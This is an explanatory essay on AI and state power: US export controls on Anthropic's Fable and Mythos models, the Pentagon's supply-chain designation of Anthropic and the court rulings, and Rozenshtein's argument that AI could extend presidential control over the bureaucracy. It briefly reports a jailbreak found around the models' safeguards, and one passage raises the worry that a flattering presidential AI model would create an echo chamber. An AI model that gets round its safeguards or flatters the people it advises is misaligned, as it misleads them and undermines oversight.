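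Mallaby called this defeatist. He said any regulation would have to be international, because a criminal could rob American bank accounts from an offshore base using a Chinese model. He also thought an inspector would need to watch fewer places than Goldsmith assumed. Most of the big clusters were in the United States, and the rest of the Western world's AI companies depended on American chips, customers or investors. Only China could build a separate supply. This is close to Goldsmith's own argument that governments control the internet through companies within their reach, and Goldsmith called it "a fair answer". It deals with third countries and some of the verification problem, but Mallaby did not really answer the objection about speed.

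In October 2026 Goldsmith interviewed the lawyer and historian Catherine Grace Katz about an earlier export control, the United States' 1925 ban on helium exports. Because of the ban, German airships had to fly on flammable hydrogen, and in 1937 the Hindenburg exploded over New Jersey. Congress then relaxed the ban, and Americans argued over whether to sell helium to Germany, where the Nazis had been using the airships for propaganda. According to Bauer and Goldsmith's episode notes, Katz made the comparison with AI. She spoke of the need to balance civilian risk against the possible benefits of a technology, and of the hubris that often comes with large-scale innovation. Her example doesn't settle the argument about chips, but it is relevant because German airships kept flying without American helium.

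### Licensing without a licence

Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Such controls can still greatly affect an American company, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

On 2 June Trump had signed a much gentler measure, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly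 did not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for a new model. The weakness, as the Congressional Research Service noted, is that a major developer could decline to take part.

Ten days later the administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had just released. Masnick (2026) reported that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. The administration directed Anthropic to halt foreign use, Hendrix (2026) writes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic shut off access, and the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

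Export controls formally restrict only what goes to foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. As in the Yahoo case, an order about some users changed the service for everyone. The legal basis was also questionable, because the Commerce Department had long advised that a company does not export software merely by letting a foreign customer use it on an American server. If the government can treat access to a chatbot as an export, it can in practice stop the release of almost any frontier model, because every large lab has foreign users.

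The June shutdown also makes the voluntary review look less voluntary, because a lab that declines to show the government its next model now knows that the government can take stronger measures. Officials finished the framework for the review in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. This system, which Congress did not vote for, is a fairly literal example of the control that Goldsmith predicted.

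### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government also has power as a customer, because it can refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, even when there is no emergency. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is about what the government can do beyond refusing to buy.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

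In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from Pentagon systems on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

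Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought that the legality of the DPA threat depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. An order to serve the Pentagon before other customers is what the DPA is for. An order to supply the same Claude without the two contractual limits is harder to justify. Commerce Department rules normally let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, though the department can direct otherwise. An order to retrain Claude never to refuse would be harder still to justify, because the same rules let a company decline to supply something it does not sell. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether it was legal.

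Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. In letters dated 3 March the Pentagon invoked two statutes, a procurement law known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Quartz (2026) reports that no American company had received such a designation before, and describes both laws as protection against foreign adversaries. However, only section 3252 specifies sabotage by an "adversary". The 2018 act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company.

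Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the courts would quickly reject the designation. Their prediction has been half right so far. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while the rest of the case went to a trial judge in California.

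The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on almost everything on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had acted without first giving it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk and that the ban on contractors' unrelated business went beyond the statute. She relied mostly on the government's own conduct as evidence. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it defended. The government's lawyers had since backed away from the memo's main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the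 Pentagon was still negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Lin rejected a separation-of-powers claim and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation harmed the company, but he found that the advocacy had not caused the designation. In the passages that Eugene Volokh reproduced in Reason, Katsas relied on the order of events. The Pentagon kept expanding its business with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. It made the designation only when he refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because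 she concluded that the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the Pentagon. But it explains the end of the contract better than the designation, which also stopped other contractors from using Anthropic on the Pentagon work it covered. Both courts accept that the government may stop buying Claude. Henderson's dissent directly addresses the harder question of whether a company becomes a security risk by insisting on its terms. Her argument is probably Anthropic's best, since judges could accept it without determining Hegseth's motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary although Congress's statements about the law point to different threats.

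On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

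Goldsmith spoke to Mallaby months before the two rulings and does not seem to have commented on either. When Mallaby described Amodei's view that the law has not caught up with what a government could do with powerful AI, Goldsmith said, "I share his concern". He did not say that Anthropic should win, or that a company's contract is the right place to fix the problem. But his work on the presidency suggests a reason to worry about the clause the Pentagon wanted. A promise to use Claude only lawfully restricts the Pentagon no more than the law on surveillance and autonomous weapons does, and the executive branch's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what that law allows.

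Goldsmith had also warned that a government that controlled these models could use them for far more powerful surveillance, and that a president could use them to direct everyone who works for him. He called this another worry in "this whole horrible calculus of trade-offs". Mallaby agreed that AI tends to centralise power, whereas the internet had spread information more widely. He thought the companies' fairly open release of their models was limiting this centralisation for now, but that it would be "very disturbing" for civil liberties if the government could demand that a lab reserve its most powerful model for official use.

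## AI as a tool of presidential control over the government

The unitary executive is the theory that all executive power belongs to the president, who may therefore direct and dismiss anyone who exercises it. This legal authority does not ensure practical control, because the president still has to find out what officials are doing, tell them what he wants, and notice when they do something else. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

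In June 2026, the Supreme Court greatly expanded the president's legal authority over officials. Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI will give presidents the practical ability to control them, and Goldsmith devoted their December 2025 conversation to testing that argument.

### Slaughter and the Federal Reserve

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. Federal law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these, and said keeping the two was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld the same restriction because it regarded the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial.

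In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled the 1935 case. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Because that power belongs to the president, he concluded, the president must be able to remove the commissioners at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the three dissenters answered that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the convention that drafted it never debated the subject.

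Roberts set the Federal Reserve aside because it may belong to a separate tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not fully control. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court refused 5–4 to let Trump remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook while her case continued. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. A few days later, in *Sai Prakash on Slaughter and Cook*, Goldsmith called the Court's analysis of this exception "remarkably thin". The Federal Reserve also regulates banks, which looks like executive power under the reasoning in *Slaughter*.

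The Court did not say whether the president may also dismiss officials below an agency's heads. Prakash, a law professor who favours the unitary executive, thought Roberts was preparing to allow this. Roberts's earlier opinions had listed an exception for "inferior officers", who work under an agency's leaders, and this one left it out. Goldsmith was less sure, since Justice Gorsuch's concurrence described the holding as limited to principal officers and Roberts himself had declined to define the bounds of executive power. If Prakash was right, Goldsmith suggested, the decision would dramatically increase the president's "vertical power" by extending it to civil servants and the officials who decide individual cases. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also considers control of the civil service the larger gain for the president, since most independent agencies have long been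 politicised.

### The presidential oracle

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) covers several ways AI could strengthen presidents, including permanent emergencies and automated law enforcement. Goldsmith was most interested in the part about the president's control of his own staff. Rozenshtein's time as a junior lawyer at the Justice Department left him thinking that the bureaucracy is nearly ungovernable. It has almost three million employees in some 400 agencies. Career officials can delay or misread an instruction, and often they don't know what the president wants. Even a president who loves policy can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues, so middle managers decide the rest.

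In Rozenshtein's account, AI removes this limit in stages. The White House could first use it to read what officials write. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, asked federal employees to list their week's accomplishments by email, and the lecture states that it used AI to assess whether their work was critical. (Rozenshtein was more cautious with Goldsmith. He said he knew only what the press had reported, and not how far DOGE had got.)

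The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict what he would want. Rozenshtein calls this model "TrumpGPT". Agencies would run their memos and draft decisions through it to get a prediction of the president's view, even on matters he had never considered, such as wetlands permits and organic labels. To keep the model accurate, staff would regularly show him a sample of its decisions and ask whether he agreed.

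In the conversation, Rozenshtein described the system as an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before they acted. Software could also make routine decisions itself, such as rulings on social security claims or import fees. He guessed that individual rulings like these make up 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume. A president with the legal right to direct everyone in the branch would then come close to doing so in practice.

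Rozenshtein intends this as a warning to supporters of the unitary executive. The Supreme Court defends presidential control partly on the ground that the whole nation elects the president. An AI system that applied the president's preferences to every decision would put that theory into practice more fully than any human staff could, and Rozenshtein thinks the result would be autocracy.

### Goldsmith's objections

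Goldsmith and Rozenshtein spoke on 8 December 2025, hours after the Supreme Court heard argument in *Slaughter*. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a reliable model of a president in the three to five years Rozenshtein had in mind. His example was the second strike in the September boat attack, which Trump had said he would not have wanted. A special operations commander had carried it out, and it was unclear whether Hegseth had been involved. Goldsmith asked why a model would have judged the president's wishes better than these men, who had planned the operation at length.

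Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. He guessed that Trump would have wanted the strike as long as it caused him no trouble, which nobody could know in advance. But he said AI should be compared with the existing staff, who are also imperfect, and Goldsmith accepted the comparison. Rozenshtein said AI would help most with obscure decisions that no political appointee is watching, and least with prominent ones like the strike, because the president's close aides already understand what he wants about as well as anyone can.

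Neither man raised the difficulty that a model would have the least to learn from on obscure decisions, because a president has said the least about them. It would have to extrapolate from his remarks on larger subjects, and he could check only a tiny fraction of the results. The guesses might still please him more than a career official's choices would, which is all Rozenshtein's argument requires. But a good deal of the power would go to the staff who chose the training data and picked which results he saw.

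Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation, since agencies arguing over a policy turn up facts the president did not know. Rozenshtein replied that whether government needs human deliberation is an empirical question, and that people who name something AI cannot do tend to be proved wrong within weeks. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model designed to predict the president's existing views is unlikely to challenge them, even if it can weigh new facts well. Rozenshtein then retreated to a smaller claim, that lawyers should worry even about a presidency that is 10 percent more powerful. Goldsmith called that claim "much more defensible and likely".

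Goldsmith also doubted that a president would want only one oracle. A well-informed president might prefer a system trained on a defence secretary chosen for his expertise, and the secretary might delegate to a system trained on somebody lower down. Rozenshtein agreed and said this would still strengthen the president. Goldsmith thought it would give the president even more control than a single oracle could. Using several systems was probably his most useful suggestion, because it eases the shortage of data. A secretary of state has views on many more foreign-policy questions than a president does. It also brings back part of the old problem, since the secretary's views are not the president's. But the president can dismiss a secretary whose system he dislikes, and after *Slaughter* he can probably dismiss the heads of most independent agencies too.

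Goldsmith also asked whether the thesis assumed away alignment, the unsolved problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and whether a president could trust such a system without a solution. Rozenshtein said he needed to assume only that AI would be better aligned with the president than his employees are, just as the debate over self-driving cars is about whether they are safer than human drivers. Goldsmith called this a "fair point". But the comparison is less favourable to AI than it sounds, because three million employees make different mistakes, some of which their colleagues catch, while copies of one model could make the same mistake in every agency at once.

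Goldsmith's last objection was that he was "very skeptical" of the government's competence to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely agreed about the full system, and admitted that enthusiasts like him forget about practical difficulties. The government has been adopting AI quickly. Its own inventory listed 3,611 uses in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). But thousands of separate uses fall far short of one system that carries the president's wishes into every office. Better models alone won't remove this obstacle, because agencies would still have to connect them to their records and procedures.

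Presidents since at least Franklin Roosevelt have tried to move decisions from the departments to the White House, but they have been held back partly by not knowing what the departments are doing. Goldsmith did have "no doubt" that AI would let the White House extract and analyse more of that information, and he thought it would probably make issuing orders more efficient. DOGE had already tried something similar with people, who went into agencies, took information and helped the White House impose its orders. Rozenshtein presented AI as the successor to the telegraph, which let Lincoln send orders to distant generals, though he noted that George McClellan could still ignore them.

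In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, also thinks sending information up to the president matters more than sending his preferences down. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office, with separate agents that might cover defence, foreign affairs and the Treasury. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. DiNapoli worries that a flattering model would create an echo chamber, and he asks whether a president who simply deferred to it would be abdicating his office. DiNapoli's version seems more likely to arrive soon than TrumpGPT, because it does not require millions of people to change how they work.

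### Asylum and law-following AI

Rozenshtein expected automation to come first in narrow areas where officials decide many similar cases. He gave asylum as a hypothetical example. A model would score every application, and the White House could adjust the model so that nobody qualified under Trump, or nearly everybody did under a President Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

A president who wants officials to grant less asylum has to change the rules or the guidance and then rely on many separate adjudicators to apply them. Some will be slow, and some will sympathise with the applicant. If the score bound them, he could affect every pending case by changing one setting. He would not have to fire anybody, so civil-service protection would make little difference. The model would only have to reflect whether the president wanted more asylum or less, not his character. This avoids Goldsmith's objection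 about unstable preferences and much of his objection about competence. His objection about deliberation remains, because an adjudicator who noticed a new kind of danger in an applicant's country could not act on it.

Goldsmith asked whether presidential control of the bureaucracy through AI is necessarily bad. He noted that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and that Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt also wanted to control it. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the other party's president with the same power, and said the choice came down to whether one likes dictatorship. Goldsmith asked why this would be dictatorship if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI.

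Rozenshtein thought the assumption about law was "doing a lot of work". Law-following AI is the idea that developers could train a system to refuse unlawful actions, much as they train chatbots to refuse certain requests. Nobody is sure how to do this, how far the Constitution allows Congress to require it, or whether Congress would want to. Even a lawful system would not settle a disagreement about democracy. Some people think the president has a special claim to speak for the country because the whole country elects him. Others think a balance between the president, Congress and career officials reflects the public's wishes better.

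In the asylum case, a law-following system should refuse a setting that rejects everyone, because Congress has provided for asylum. A setting that rejects most doubtful applications is much harder to judge. The law protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and lawyers often disagree about who qualifies. Somebody has to tell the system which reading to follow. Goldsmith did not make this point to Rozenshtein, but his account of the presidency implies that an executive branch lawyer would usually decide. In 2003, a system that followed the Office of Legal Counsel would have approved interrogations under the opinions that Goldsmith later withdrew. It also would not have threatened to resign over Stellar Wind, as Justice Department officials did.

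O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the executive branch should get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Rozenshtein suggests something similar but admits that a president could veto the bill. *Slaughter* is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A law requiring a human officer to review and explain every automated denial might well survive, because it would be closer to those procedures than to a limit on firing people.

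### The interview with Caleb Nelson

Goldsmith returned to the unitary executive in *Caleb Nelson on Slaughter and the "Dictatorial Presidency"* (2026), an interview he published in October. Nelson, a law professor at Virginia and a prominent originalist, had written a paper attacking the *Slaughter* decision. He told Goldsmith that many conservatives resisted strong claims of presidential power from the New Deal until the 1970s. By the 1980s, he said, Republicans expected to win the presidency often and Congress rarely, which gave them a political reason to like a theory that favoured presidents. The theory also offered them a way to rein in regulators.

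Nelson argues, in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Nelson on the Dictatorial Presidency* (2026), that the Constitution's text is at best ambiguous about removal and that the Court has its history wrong. He also thinks the Court neglects the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws for carrying the executive power into effect. If he is right, Congress has a textual basis for protecting civil servants, and probably for regulating the AI systems a president makes them use.

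These are Nelson's views. Goldsmith called the paper "a bit of a takedown" and said conservatives who believe in the theory have an almost theological commitment to it, a comment more on its supporters than on Article II. The two men focused especially on the danger to the civil service, the question Goldsmith thought *Slaughter* had left open. They ended with the Federal Reserve, and Nelson objected that the Court was willing to consider the consequences of its theory there but not elsewhere. In his conversation with Prakash, Goldsmith had made the narrower complaint that the justices barely explained the exception.
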